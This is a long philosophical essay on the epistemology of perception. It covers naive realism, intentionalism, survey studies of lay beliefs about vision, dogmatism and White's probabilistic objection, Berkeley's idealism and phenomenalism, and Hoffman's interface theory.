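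On this view, light reaches the woman's retina and activity spreads through her visual cortex, as textbooks describe. This process acquaints her with the tomato, whose own colour and shape partly constitute what her experience is like. French and Phillips say that naive realists can even accept that the visual system computes the distal object from the proximal stimulus, provided they don't identify the result of that computation with the experience.

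In *What Can the Naïve Realist Say about Total Hallucinations?*, Logue and Raleigh quote Mark Johnston, who denies that seeing is "the next event after the visual system operates" and takes it to be the whole physical process, including the part outside the body. If he is right, Russell was wrong to put the experience of seeing the sun at the end of a series that starts with the sun, because seeing the sun is the whole series. An inferential realist can accept this use of "seeing" and still ask about the brain state at the end of the series. If that state could occur without the sun and would then be just like seeing it, the question of whether we perceive the sun directly arises again.

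Naive realists disagree about how much the tomato contributes to what it is like to see it. Logue and Raleigh arrange their views along a spectrum. At one end is what David Chalmers calls Eden, where we see an apple's perfect redness without any causal chain. At the other end, what an experience is like depends entirely on the perceiver's internal state. Logue and Raleigh think that science has ruled out Eden, but they place M. G. F. Martin and Bill Brewer fairly near it, although Brewer adds a third element to the relation between perceiver and object that includes viewpoint and lighting. Keith Allen can also stay fairly close to Eden, because he treats redness as a basic quality of the tomato, although the tomato's microphysical properties somehow determine that quality.

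Heather Logue takes a middle position, on which the tomato and the woman's visual system jointly determine what her experience is like. This fits more easily with what we know about colour vision. However, the more the woman's visual system contributes, the less she can learn about the tomato from her experience. Logue and Raleigh acknowledge that philosophers who take middle positions have yet to say what the limits on this contribution are.

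### The tomato as what the experience represents

Intentionalists compare seeing to thinking. A woman who thinks about Paris has a thought, but she is thinking about Paris, not about her thought. Similarly, they say, a woman who sees a tomato has an experience that represents a tomato, but she doesn't perceive the experience. Intentionalists therefore don't have to posit the "inner analog of vision" that, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objects of Perception*, indirect realists need to explain how she perceives sense-data.

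On their account, light from the tomato puts the woman's brain into a state that represents something red and round at a certain distance, and she sees the tomato if the tomato causes that state in the right way. John Searle held that her experience also represents the tomato as causing that very experience.

Naive realists complain that this leaves out the tomato's presence. In winter, a person can think of a churchyard as it is in spring, but when she looks at it, what she sees depends on how it is now. Intentionalists can reply that the light now reaching her eyes controls her visual representation, which explains why her experience changes when the churchyard does. But naive realists also want the churchyard itself to be present in her experience, which representation cannot provide because a person can represent a churchyard that does not exist.

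For the same reason, critics call intentionalism only half direct. On this view, when there is a tomato, it causes the woman's experience but is not part of it, which Russell and Pearce also think. An inferential realist could accept the intentionalist's whole theory of experience and disagree only about whether the woman's belief in the tomato needs support from other beliefs. Intentionalism is therefore a rival to inferential realism only if it comes with a separate argument for immediate justification.

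### Naive realism against the sceptic

Naive realists have more resources for answering scepticism, and Logue has used them. In *World in Mind* (2018), she argued that what an experience is like is "extended", meaning that it literally incorporates things in the perceiver's surroundings. She used this to support a new version of epistemological disjunctivism, a view that John McDowell and Duncan Pritchard defend. Epistemological disjunctivists say that a woman who sees a tomato has a better reason to believe it is there than a woman who hallucinates one. Her reason is that she *sees* that there is a tomato, which could not be true if there were none. Logue has also written a book, *An Anti-Sceptical Metaphysics and Epistemology of Perception* (Cambridge University Press, 2026).

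Bayes' rule shows the appeal of this strategy. If the woman's evidence is only that there seems to be a tomato, it can't favour the real-world hypothesis over a well-designed vat story. But if her evidence includes the tomato itself, it rules out the story that she is a brain in an otherwise empty universe, since the probability that such a brain is looking at a tomato is zero. She then doesn't need to appeal to another advantage of the real-world hypothesis, such as simplicity.

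The obvious objection is that a brain in a vat would reason the same way and be wrong. A naive realist can answer that the brain's mistake doesn't deprive the woman of her evidence. French and Phillips note that indistinguishability may run in only one direction, so that someone who is hallucinating can't tell that she isn't seeing, but someone who is seeing can tell that she isn't hallucinating. Similarly, very drunk people often can't tell that they are drunk, though sober people can usually tell that they are sober.

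Even so, the argument works only for someone who actually sees a tomato. Naive realism says that *if* the woman sees a tomato, it is part of her experience. A sceptic can accept that and ask why she should think she sees one. The argument can explain how she knows about the tomato, if she does, but it gives someone who really doubts no reason to stop doubting. Reid would not have minded, since he thought the sceptic had no right to demand such a reason. An inferential realist who hopes to answer the sceptic on the sceptic's own terms will want an argument that provides one.

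### Whether common sense is direct realist

Many direct realists think that the burden of proof is on the sceptic and the inferential realist, because direct realism is common sense. Hume, who rejected it, called it the "universal and primary opinion of all men". Shrock (2021), in *Why Direct Realism?*, lists common sense first among the view's advantages and tells readers that they probably believe it already. On this argument, we should accept direct realism unless there are good reasons against it, and its opponents must also explain how common sense went wrong.

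The philosophers Eugen Fischer and Keith Allen and the psychologist Paul Engelhardt have tested whether laypeople are direct realists. In their first survey, in 2023, they asked 100 people to rate their agreement with statements about vision. At least 40 per cent endorsed direct realism, at least 40 per cent endorsed indirect realism, and over 20 per cent endorsed both.

A direct realist might reply that indirect realism is old science that has spread into popular culture, as Newton's theory of light has, and that only direct realism is common sense in the relevant way. To test this reply, Fischer and colleagues (2025) asked 200 people in the UK how scientifically accurate various statements were, and analysed the answers of 196. None had studied a natural science, psychology or philosophy at university. If the reply were right, most of them should have rated indirect realism as the more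 scientific view.

Fewer than half of the participants rated any given core statement as accurate. These statements concerned whether we see just an object or a mental image of it. At most 46.4 per cent rated a direct realist statement as accurate, and at most 41.3 per cent an indirect realist one. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings of these statements all fell between 3.6 and 4.2, compared with 5.1 for the statement that white light contains all colours of light. Only 31.6 per cent of the participants rated indirect realism as accurate and direct realism as not.

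Fischer and colleagues conclude that both views function as naive theories for most people. Their results are strong evidence against the reply about leaked science, but don't fully support this conclusion. The midpoint of the scale meant "not sure", and a person who isn't sure whether a statement is scientific does not necessarily think it naive.

The same team, Allen, Fischer and Engelhardt (2026), reported three more studies in *Direct or Indirect Realism?*, partly to find out whether people who agree with these statements actually believe them. In the first, 500 people rated 48 statements, for example that someone looking at an orange sees just the orange and not a mental image of it. Other statements were about whether people consciously work out what they are looking at, and whether looking tells them what a thing is or only what it looks like. The participants also watched short animations,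 one of which showed an apple appearing on a screen inside a head. The second study used 32 of the statements and four of the animations with 319 new people. The simplest analysis counted people as endorsing a view if their average rating for its statements was above the midpoint.

| View endorsed | First study (500 people) | Second study (319 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct realism only | 43.0% | 31.3% |
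| Indirect realism only | 34.4% | 23.5% |
| Both | 13.4% | 23.3% |
| Neither | 9.2% | 21.9% |

Counting people who endorsed both views, slightly more than half of each sample supported direct realism and slightly less than half supported indirect realism. Depending on the analysis, 13 to 26 per cent endorsed both views in words. Others endorsed only direct realism in words but agreed with the animation of the inner screen and understood it. Including them raises the share who agreed with both views to 21 to 31 per cent. Most of these people also said that the opposing statements could not both be true.

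In the third study, 59 people took the survey twice, four weeks apart. Their answers were fairly stable, which suggests they weren't making them up on the spot. They also read about a man whose brain a scientist had put in a vat, and said how confident they were that nothing like this had happened to them. People who thought that looking at a thing tells you only how it looks tended to be less confident (correlation −0.44). This fits Reid's suspicion that the theory of ideas encourages scepticism, although the sample was small and a correlation can't show which belief came first.

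These figures have several limitations. The participants all lived in the UK, and in the two large studies their average age was under 30 and almost all had been to university. "Mental image" is vague, and some people may have agreed that they see one because they know that the brain processes what the eyes take in. Some of the indirect realist statements were also about *consciously* working out that a lemon is a lemon, which inferential realists don't believe anyone does. The surveys therefore do not measure how many people are inferential realists. They do not measure support for naive realism either, because an intentionalist could accept all the direct realist statements.

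### The burden of proof

The surveys still make it hard to claim that we should accept direct realism by default because it is common sense. If nearly half of ordinary people accept a view that conflicts with it, direct realists also have to explain why so many people are wrong. The surveys are hard to dismiss as biased against direct realism, since Allen is a naive realist who has himself argued from common sense.

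Fischer and colleagues discuss two ways of rescuing the appeal to common sense. The first draws on Strawson, who thought human thinking has a central core that doesn't change with time or place. A direct realist could say that only this core counts as common sense. But Allen and colleagues suspect that both direct and indirect realism come from mental habits nearly everyone shares. They trace indirect realism to a simplified model the brain uses to keep track of attention, and direct realism to what we learn about seeing from watching people see things. If they are right, both views might belong to the core. Their explanation is speculative, and surveys in other cultures would be a better test. The second way is to count only the beliefs people keep after thinking carefully. Nobody has yet tried this with beliefs about vision, but prompting people to reflect did not change their answers in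 experiments on other philosophical questions.

None of this makes direct realism less likely to be true than its rivals. Inferential realism doesn't become the default view either, and Reid's reply to Hume's table argument is as good as before. A direct realist can still appeal to what experience is like, to science or to arguments about justification.

The surveys also don't undermine a more modest appeal to common sense. Respondents answered questions about what happens when someone looks at an orange, not about whether oranges exist. A person can have confused and contradictory opinions about how she sees and still have no doubt that there is fruit in her kitchen. Reid's most important claim was that she is entitled to believe in the fruit without an argument, and that claim doesn't depend on anyone having a good theory of vision.

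## Justified belief without inference

Reid's claim that a person may believe in the fruit in her kitchen without an argument has a more exact modern form. Several philosophers accept some version of the following principle:

If it perceptually seems to you that p, you have some justification for believing p, unless something defeats it.

Here p is whatever the experience represents, for instance that there is something red and round on the counter. James Pryor calls his version dogmatism. Michael Huemer's version, which he calls phenomenal conservatism, is broader because it also covers seemings that don't come from the senses. On both versions, the justification is immediate, which inferential realists deny.

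### What the woman needs, and what she doesn't

Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, draws on G. E. Moore, who offered his two hands as proof that there are external objects. Moore admitted that he couldn't prove they were hands but said he knew it anyway. Although most people find this unsatisfactory, Pryor thinks Moore was right about what he knew, because a person can be justified in believing something without being able to offer a reason that a sceptic would accept.

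On Pryor's account, the woman needs only an experience that represents something red and round in front of her. She doesn't need to have a view about whether her eyes work or to notice that she is having an experience. Pryor avoids calling the experience her "evidence" because that suggests she starts from a premise about herself. He compares her to someone who is justified in believing that p and q are both true. That person is thereby justified in believing p, without first having to observe that she is justified in believing both.

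Further evidence can defeat this justification. The woman might learn that the kitchen bulb is red, or that her husband has bought wax fruit. Pryor also imagines a ticker tape running across the bottom of someone's visual field with the message that she is a brain in a vat. She would then need an independent reason to reject that claim. But the mere possibility that she is a brain in a vat does not defeat her justification, because it is not evidence that she is one.

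Pryor claims immediate justification only for what an experience represents without the help of background knowledge. A driver who sees her fuel gauge at "E" may believe at once that she is out of petrol, but her justification depends partly on what she knows about gauges. Similarly, we see that someone is a policeman partly by seeing a figure in a blue coat. Pryor leaves it to psychologists to find out whether experience represents whole hands without such help, or only the surfaces facing us. If it represents only surfaces, the woman's belief that she is looking at a *tomato* rests on background knowledge. Even then, inferential realism gains little support, since the red surface she sees is still outside her mind.

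Pryor uses the principle to block what he considers the best sceptical argument. The sceptic says that an experience can justify a belief only if the perceiver already has independent reason to reject the demon and vat hypotheses. If her only reasons for rejecting them come from perception, her experiences can't justify any beliefs about the external world. Dogmatists deny that she needs the independent reason. This won't persuade anyone who really doubts that there is an external world, and Pryor doesn't expect it to. He wants to show people who already think they have justified beliefs that they can keep them without contradicting anything obvious about perception.

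### Why the nature of experience doesn't settle it

Intentionalists can accept the principle most easily, because they hold that experiences represent things as being some way. A sense-datum theorist can accept it too, but she has to explain what it is for something to *seem* to be the case, since a red patch does not itself represent a tomato. Price could have answered with his view that when we sense the patch, we simply accept that a thing is there.

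Roderick Chisholm's view is closer to inferential realism. He thought that perceptual beliefs do rest on beliefs about how things appear, but that nobody needs an argument to move from one to the other. He said it is a basic principle that a person who is justified in believing she is appeared to as if p has some justification for believing p. Lyons reports the complaint that this gives the answer we want without explaining why it is true, and the same complaint applies to Pryor and Huemer. A desire that p also represents p, but it does not justify believing p. Pryor replies, as Moretti (2015) explains in *In defence of dogmatism*, that experiences have a distinctive feel of seeming to ascertain that something is true. A critic can still ask why a feeling of ascertaining something should count in its favour.

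### Toddlers and the rest of us

The best reason to accept the principle is that many perceivers seem to know things by sight without being able to think about their own experiences. Byrne (2014), in *McDowell and Wright on Anti-Scepticism, etc*, points out that many three-year-olds show little or no understanding of the difference between accurate and illusory perception. They still know where the biscuits are, and neither they nor most animals could know this if it required a premise such as "I am having an experience as of biscuits". Byrne adds that adults share their basic perceptual equipment with children and some other primates, so there is no reason to think that adults know by sight in an entirely different way.

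Adults have the concept of an experience, but they seldom form beliefs about their own experiences. When someone asks why you think there's an apple on the table, you say that you can see it, without adding that you have reason to trust your eyes. Introspection can also be difficult, and paying attention to an experience may change it.

An inferential realist has a partial answer to this, since the driver's belief about her petrol depends for its justification on what the gauge reads, even if she never consciously considers the reading. Frank Jackson said that the question is how we justify our perceptual beliefs, and that how we arrive at them matters little. Byrne replies that the history of a belief does matter. If I guess that P and later find good evidence for it, my guess was still only a guess. This seems right. Toddlers are also a harder case than drivers, because a driver could easily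 come to believe that the needle points to "E", while a toddler may be unable to form the required premise about her experience. Inferential realists can't attribute the inference to the toddler's brain instead, because, as Byrne points out, it works from activity in her photoreceptors and not from premises about experiences.

Byrne, however, is not a dogmatist of Pryor's kind. He warns that dropping the inference isn't enough if we still say that a perceptual belief is justified exactly *as if* the perceiver had inferred it from her experience. A sceptic can still ask how such inconclusive justification could support knowledge. John McDowell, an epistemological disjunctivist, would deny that the justification is inconclusive when the woman really sees a tomato. Pryor grants that it is inconclusive even then, but finds this acceptable.

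### Reliability in place of seeming

Reliabilists also think that perceptual beliefs can be justified without inference, but for a different reason. On Alvin Goldman's theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, provided the believer has no reason to think the process unreliable. She doesn't need to know that the process is reliable, or even to have an experience. People with blindsight, who have damage to the early visual cortex, can make reliable judgements about things in front of them without any visual experience of them, and on a simple version of reliabilism their beliefs can count as justified.

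The two approaches disagree about a woman who has just become a brain in a vat. Her experiences haven't changed, so dogmatists say that when she seems to see a tomato, she is still justified in believing there is one. Simple reliabilism implies that she isn't, because her beliefs now come from a process that gets almost everything wrong. Most people find the dogmatist's verdict more natural, but other cases favor reliabilism. Suppose that Jack looks angry to Jill only because she has an irrational fear that he is angry. The principle implies that she has some justification for believing that he is. Huemer accepts this because he thinks there is nothing more appropriate for her to believe, given how Jack looks to her. A reliabilist can object that seeing what you fear is an unreliable way to form beliefs. Huemer's verdict is harder to accept, because Jill's fear seems to have produced the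 experience that supports it.

Ernest Sosa, who thinks of reliability as a matter of skill, distinguishes two grades of knowledge. A person has animal knowledge if her belief is true because she formed it competently. She has reflective knowledge if she also competently believes that she did so. For Sosa, only reflective knowledge requires a reason to trust one's senses. An inferential realist could therefore concede that a toddler has animal knowledge and claim only that reflective knowledge of the external world depends on inference. But Sosa doubts that abduction from experience alone can justify belief in the common-sense world, as Carter recounts in *Abduction, Skepticism, and Indirect Realism*.

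### The untested speedometer

Suppose a driver has never tested her speedometer's accuracy. It reads 50, so she concludes that she is doing 50. She then compares the reading with that conclusion and decides that the speedometer was right this time. After a hundred such comparisons, all of which match, she concludes that the speedometer is reliable. She has learned nothing about its reliability, because the comparisons would also have matched if it always read double her actual speed.

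Jonathan Vogel and Stewart Cohen think that theories like dogmatism make knowledge too easy. Cohen, in *Why Basic Knowledge is Easy Knowledge*, calls knowledge basic if a person has it before she knows that its source is reliable. If a woman has basic knowledge that a tomato is red, and can tell by introspection that it looks red, she can conclude that her colour vision worked. She can then repeat this reasoning for everything else in the kitchen. McBride (2017), in *A Puzzle for Dogmatism*, discusses a shorter version, in which someone reasons that a table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table with red lights shining on it, all without checking the lights.

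Reliabilists face this problem as well, since each step in the woman's reasoning may come from a reliable process. Dogmatists can at least say that the driver goes wrong at the start, because her experience does not represent her speed and she needs a reason to trust an instrument. But the woman's procedure shares a fault with the driver's, since neither could ever have revealed a mistake.

Some dogmatists accept the result, and regard it as an advantage that we can use our senses to learn that we aren't brains in vats. But they then have to approve of a test that nobody could fail. Others could say that the woman is justified in believing the table is red, but that her reasoning gives her no new justification for rejecting the possibility that it's a white table under red lights. This is more plausible, but if she knows that a red table can't be white, she presumably does have justification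 for rejecting it. If that justification didn't come from looking at the table, dogmatists have to explain where it came from.

Philosophers who hold that we must know our senses are reliable before we can gain knowledge through them avoid the problem of easy knowledge, but they must find a reason to trust the senses that doesn't come from the senses.

### White's objection

White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, uses probability theory to argue that an experience as of a hand justifies believing there is a hand only if the perceiver has independent justification for rejecting the alternatives in which there merely appears to be one.

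Let E be "I have an experience as of a hand", and let D be "there is no hand, but I have an experience as of one". Imagine a magician's box from which a hand may or may not stick out. In 100 shows, a real hand appears 49 times, a perfect rubber one appears once, and nothing appears the other 50 times. Before looking, a spectator who knows this should give D a probability of 0.01 and E a probability of 0.5. Since D can be true only if E is, Bayes' rule gives

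P(D | E) = P(D) / P(E) = 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02.

| | Before looking | After the experience |
|---|---|---|
| There is a hand | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| D: no hand, but an experience as of one | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| D is false | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The experience makes it much more probable that there is a hand, but it also doubles the probability of D, so it can't be what justifies the spectator in rejecting D. Because D is false whenever there is a hand, she can never be more confident that there is a hand than that D is false. After looking, her confidence that there is a hand can't exceed the 0.99 confidence she had beforehand that D is false.

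In another of White's examples, someone draws one of three cards at random while you sleep. If it is the first card, they replace your hands with fakes. If it is the second, they leave your hands alone, and if it is the third, they remove them and leave the stumps. You know the procedure when you wake up and seem to see a hand. Your confidence that you don't have fake hands should fall from 2/3 to 1/2, because you can rule out the stumps but not the fakes.

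### What the replies cost

Nico Silins accepts the mathematics but denies that it refutes dogmatism. Whenever the woman is justified in believing there is a hand, she is also justified in believing that she exists, yet her belief in the hand doesn't rest on her belief in her own existence. She might likewise need justification for rejecting D without her belief in the hand resting on it. Moretti objects that this doesn't explain why her confidence in the hand can't exceed her confidence that D is false, which is what we would expect if her belief in the hand did rest on rejecting D. Silins also gives up using the experience against the sceptic, since the justification for rejecting D has to come from elsewhere.

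Others change the theory of probability. Moretti describes a proposal by Pryor on which a person's confidence in D and her confidence that D is false can add up to less than one, which leaves room for both to rise. Kung (2010), in *On having no reason*, holds that evidence can support a hypothesis without making it more probable. Someone new to a card game may split her confidence evenly out of ignorance, and then learn that the true odds are even. She has gained a reason although her confidence hasn't changed. The example is good, but it is harder to believe that she gains a reason when her confidence goes down. Dogmatists who make such changes also have to give up parts of a theory that works very well elsewhere.

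Miller (2016), in *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, keeps Bayesian updating but disputes White's choice of evidence. White has the perceiver update on E, a claim about her experience. But dogmatists think the experience also immediately justifies "there is a hand", so she should update on that too. If the experience directly raises her confidence in the hand to 0.995, D can have a probability of at most 0.005, half what it was. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, which only covers how to adjust her other beliefs once an experience has changed one of them.

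For the magician's spectator, though, a confidence of 0.995 would be far too high, since she knows that one in fifty of the hands she seems to see is rubber. Miller can reply that this knowledge partly defeats her justification, but he has to account for the defeat outside the mathematical model. He also has to allow updating on claims that remain uncertain, because a perceiver who became certain of the hand could hardly change her mind later. The model then doesn't determine how confident an experience should make her when she has no frequencies to go on, as with brains in vats.

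Moretti argues instead that an experience as of a hand differs from the belief that one is having such an experience. The belief fits D, while the experience represents a hand, which D rules out. So the experience alone could count against D even though the belief counts in its favour. But Moretti agrees with White that once a person has both, her justification for denying that the hand is fake should go down. She would therefore have more justification for denying this if she never thought about her experience, but anyone arguing with a sceptic is already thinking about it.

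White's objection is most convincing when the perceiver knows how often fakes occur, and it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to refute the sceptic by looking at a hand. But it doesn't show that inferential realism is true, because the independent justification White demands need not come from an inference to the best explanation, or from evidence of any kind. Wright, in *The Perils of Dogmatism* (2007), prefers entitlement, a rational warrant that a person has without evidence. An inferential realist who thinks entitlement is granted too easily has to show that the real-world hypothesis deserves its high prior probability.

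## Views that infer less: idealism, the interface theory and structural realism

An inferential realist can try to give the real-world hypothesis a high prior probability by claiming less. A claim is never less probable than a stronger claim that implies it, so the woman takes less of a risk if she believes only that something causes her experience of a tomato than if she adds that it is round and red. Someone who denies that matter exists and puts something else in its place loses this advantage, because they have a new hypothesis to defend. George Berkeley and the phenomenalists deny that there is any matter apart from experience. Donald Hoffman thinks there is a reality beyond our perceptions that does not resemble them. In 1927, Russell thought we could know the structure of the external world but not what it is like in itself.

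### Berkeley's case against matter

The Irish philosopher Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), argued that houses and mountains are things we perceive, that we perceive only our own ideas, and that ideas cannot exist unperceived. It follows that houses and mountains cannot exist unperceived. Direct realists reject the second premise, as Reid came to do. Inferential realists can reject the first, because they hold that we infer houses from our experiences and do not observe the houses themselves.

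Berkeley had a separate argument against Locke, who thought that our ideas of shape resemble the shapes of bodies, but our ideas of colour resemble nothing in them. Berkeley replied that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea", and asked how a colour could be like something invisible. His question challenges anyone who thinks the roundness in the woman's experience resembles the roundness of a tomato nobody has ever observed. An inferential realist can avoid it by claiming correspondence rather than resemblance. For example, higher notes correspond to faster vibrations of the air, even though a high note does not resemble a rapid vibration.

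Berkeley also attacked the inference to matter directly. He argued that a mind with exactly your sensations, in the same order and just as vivid, would have all your reasons for believing in bodies even if there were none. To the objection that bodies are at least the easier explanation of our sensations, he replied that they explain nothing, since materialists admit they cannot understand how a body could act on a mind. This asks too much of an explanation. We can have good reason to believe that one thing causes another without knowing how, as sailors did when they believed that lemons cured scurvy long before anyone understood the mechanism.

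Berkeley's system depends on a similar inference. When he opened his eyes in daylight, he could not choose what he saw, so he concluded that something other than his own will caused his sensations. He thought ideas were inert and had already rejected matter, so he concluded that the cause was a spirit. He inferred from the regularity of his sensations that this spirit was wise and benevolent. But a lesser spirit could have given him the same sensations, and he would then have had the same reasons for believing in God. Inferring an infinite mind does not look more cautious than inferring matter.

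Berkeley's most notorious argument needs no premises about causes. He challenged his readers to conceive of a tree that exists when nobody perceives or thinks of it, and pointed out that whoever tries is thinking of the tree. The argument confuses what someone imagines with the fact that she is imagining it. She can imagine a tree that nobody is thinking of, just as a painter can paint a room as empty while standing in it.

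### The tree when nobody is looking

Berkeley took ordinary objects to be collections of ideas that regularly occur together. For him, an apple is a certain colour, taste, smell and shape that people have found together often enough to give them one name. He wanted to keep most of what people ordinarily believe about trees, including that two people can see and touch the same tree on different days. A tree could not then be a single idea, because each idea is brief and private and belongs to one sense.

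This still leaves the question of whether a tree exists when nobody perceives it. McDonough (2011), in *Berkeley on Ordinary Objects*, discusses three answers that scholars have found in Berkeley's writings. Jonathan Bennett thinks Berkeley did not much care. The tree might stop existing and start again, and nobody could notice, because God could give us the same perceptions we would have had if it had been there all along. Bennett adds that Berkeley missed an easy way to avoid this result. If a tree is a collection of ideas, it can last through a gap in which nobody perceives it, as long as someone perceives one part of the collection before the gap and someone perceives another part after it.

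The more famous answer is that God perceives the tree. In Berkeley's *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713), his spokesman Philonous agrees that a gardener's tree exists outside the gardener's mind, and adds that it exists in God's. George Pitcher objected that God also has ideas of everything that could have existed but does not, such as a purple man with three heads, so an idea in God's mind cannot be enough to keep a tree in existence.

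Berkeley could have replied by drawing on his answer to Lady Percival, who had asked how God could have created trees before there were any creatures to perceive them. He answered that the trees had always been in God's mind, and that God created them by willing that they become perceptible to others. The tree in the empty garden is then more than a thought of God's, since anyone who walked into the garden would see it. God has not willed that the purple man be perceptible to others. As McDonough suggests, Berkeley's different answers may be parts of one view.

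If the tree's existence requires only that anyone who looked would see it, God seems unnecessary to the account. John Stuart Mill left God out when he defined matter as "the Permanent Possibility of Sensation". Skorupski traces phenomenalism to Berkeley but credits Mill with its first developed form. Phenomenalists treat sensations as the basic constituents of reality and try to construct the external world from actual and possible sensations. On their view, "there is a table in the next room" means roughly that someone who went in would have table-experiences.

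Leslie Allan, in *The Existence of Mind-Independent Physical Objects*, objects that such a translation leaves out part of what the woman means. When she says there is a table next door, she is saying how things are now, as well as what would happen if somebody looked. We also expect what would happen to depend on how things are. For example, a glass would break if it fell because of how its molecules hold together. The phenomenalist says that the woman would see a table if she went next door, but he cannot explain this by saying that there is a table there, since on his view the two statements express the same fact. Unlike Berkeley, he does not have God's will to explain it either.

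The translation is also very hard to carry out. In *Anti-Realism*, a chapter of his 2011 book *Perception and Its Objects*, Bill Brewer sketches how it might begin. "That table is brown" would be true if I am having a brown-table experience, I would have others in various circumstances, and you would have one if you were in my study. But "my study" refers to a physical place, so it needs translating too. The phenomenalist must also allow for brown tables that look some other colour in odd lighting, and must describe the lighting without mentioning physical things such as lamps. Brewer notes that it may be impossible to do all this without circularity.

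### Dreams and the missing explanation

Berkeley held that tables are collections of ideas, but he still distinguished real tables from dreamed ones. He argued that sensations are more vivid than what we imagine and do not depend on our will, while dreams are dim, irregular and confused. Even a very lively dream, he said, does not connect with what happened before and after it. He added that a materialist has no other way to tell dreams from reality. A person can recognise a dream only by a difference she perceives, and Berkeley's view keeps everything she perceives.

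He was right about this, but being able to tell dreams from waking life does not explain what the difference is. A materialist can say that a vivid and coherent dream would misrepresent the world even if the dreamer never found out, but this is much harder for a phenomenalist to say. If a brain in a vat had perfectly coherent tomato-experiences for eighty years, they would satisfy his definition of a real tomato. Some philosophers welcome this kind of result, and Chalmers argues for a similar one about simulated worlds on different grounds. If phenomenalism is true, a sceptic cannot describe a world in which our experience is the same but most of our ordinary beliefs are false. But telling the woman that by "tomato" she only ever meant her experiences will not help her if she wonders whether there is anything behind them.

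Berkeley thought he had an advantage over Locke because, on his view, we perceive the real things themselves and not representations of something hidden. Brewer argues that Berkeley, too, ends up explaining our experience by something we don't experience. When a coin looks round from the front and elliptical from the side, or a jumper looks red outdoors but looked mauve in the shop, there should be some explanation. We would ordinarily appeal to the coin or the jumper, but Berkeley appeals to God's will, which we know only through its effects.

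Brewer compares Berkeley's position with a modern one based on the work of David Lewis, who argued that we can never know the intrinsic nature of the basic physical properties, only the roles they play. On both views, something we know only by its effects explains our experiences, and the remaining choice is what ordinary words such as "table" refer to.

| What "table" refers to | If God's will explains experience | If an unknown physical reality explains it |
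|---|---|---|
| Something beyond human experience | Tables are ideas in God's mind | Tables consist of unknown physical stuff |
| A collection of people's experiences | Tables consist of human ideas | The same, but with an unknown physical cause |
| Nothing, taken by itself | Sentences about tables translate into sentences about experience | The same, but with an unknown physical cause |

None of these views makes the table both something that experience presents to us and something that would be the same if nobody experienced it. Brewer thinks we should want both, and concludes that the object itself must be what we are acquainted with and what explains how it looks. An inferential realist has already given up the idea that experience presents the table itself to us, so Brewer's argument should not worry her much. It is more damaging to idealists, who often argue for their view by saying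 that it leaves nothing hidden.

Bernardo Kastrup, one of the best-known contemporary idealists, accepts that much of reality is hidden from us. He holds that there is a single universal consciousness and that each of us is a dissociated part of it, somewhat like a personality in dissociative identity disorder. The physical world is how the rest of that consciousness appears to us. On this view a tree does not depend on the people who see it, and Kastrup can say most of what a realist says about it. He argues that his view is simpler because we know that experience exists, while matter would be a second kind of thing. But nobody has observed a universal consciousness either, so Kastrup still has to infer from experience that something exists outside the perceiver's own mind. He also claims to know that it is mental, which Russell in 1927 would have thought more than anyone could infer.

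### Hoffman's desktop

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks evolution gives us a reason to distrust perception. Mark and colleagues (2010), including Hoffman, compare perception to a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue and sit in the corner of the screen, but the file itself is not blue or in the corner of the computer. The icon is useful because it hides the circuits and software the user would otherwise have to deal with. Helmholtz had already called sensations signs that need not resemble their causes, and Hoffman adds that we should expect them not to. *The interface theory of perception*, by Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, extends this claim even to space, time and the shapes of objects.

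A simplified example of the kind the group has simulated shows why. Suppose that patches of land contain between 0 and 100 units of some resource, with every amount equally likely. To a creature, 50 units are worth 100 points, and the value falls steadily to zero at 0 and 100 units. Salt is a bit like this, since too little and too much are both harmful. The creature repeatedly chooses between two patches, but it has only two percepts, so it can sort the amounts into only two groups.

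| How the creature sorts amounts | First percept | Second percept | Average points per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By quantity | 0 to 50 (worth 50 on average) | 50 to 100 (worth 50 on average) | 50 |
| By usefulness | 25 to 75 (worth 75 on average) | All other amounts (worth 25 on average) | 62.5 |

The creature that sorts by quantity can tell a small amount from a large one, but it does no better than choosing at random, because small and large amounts are equally useful on average. The other creature cannot tell 10 units from 90, but it will leave more offspring because it gets a good patch whenever at least one of the two patches is good, which happens three times out of four.

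The example depends on the creatures having few percepts. A creature that saw the exact amount and knew what it was worth would always pick the better patch and average about 66.7 points, more than either of the others. The example also depends on usefulness not always increasing with quantity. If it did, sorting by quantity would be the same as sorting by usefulness.

### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

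Hoffman and his colleagues state a more general result in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020). They compare two creatures that have the same percepts but use them differently. Any percept might come from several states of the world. The "truth" creature works out which state is most probable and acts on what that state would be worth. The "fitness-only" creature ignores the states and acts on what each percept is worth on average.

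Suppose a hazy green patch has a 40 per cent chance of holding 50 units, which this time are worth 10 points. Otherwise it holds 0 or 100 units, which are worth nothing. A clear blue patch always holds an amount worth 6 points. The truth creature takes the green patch because the most probable amount there is worth 10 points, but it averages only 4. The fitness-only creature takes the blue patch and gets 6.

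The theorem concerns how often such cases arise if we consider every possible way of assigning probabilities and payoffs to states of the world. With N percepts, the fitness-only strategy strictly beats the truth strategy in a proportion of at least

(N − 3) / (N − 1)

of them. With three percepts this guarantees nothing, but with 11 it is 80 per cent and with 101 it is 98 per cent. Since selection depends only on expected payoff, Hoffman and his colleagues conclude that it would drive the truth strategy to extinction.

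The theorem depends heavily on what counts as perceiving the truth. Its truth creature makes a single best guess and then treats it as certain. A more sensible creature would remember that the green patch has a 60 per cent chance of being worthless, weight each payoff by its probability, and get an expected payoff of 4. It would then choose the blue patch and do exactly as well as the fitness-only creature, while still representing amounts. The theorem shows that ignoring uncertainty puts a creature at a disadvantage, and someone can accept this and still think that evolution favours accurate perception.

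Counting every assignment of payoffs is also doubtful. Most possible assignments are erratic, so that 49 units might be deadly, 50 delicious and 51 deadly again. In nature, similar amounts usually have similar effects, so a slightly wrong guess about the amount usually does little harm.

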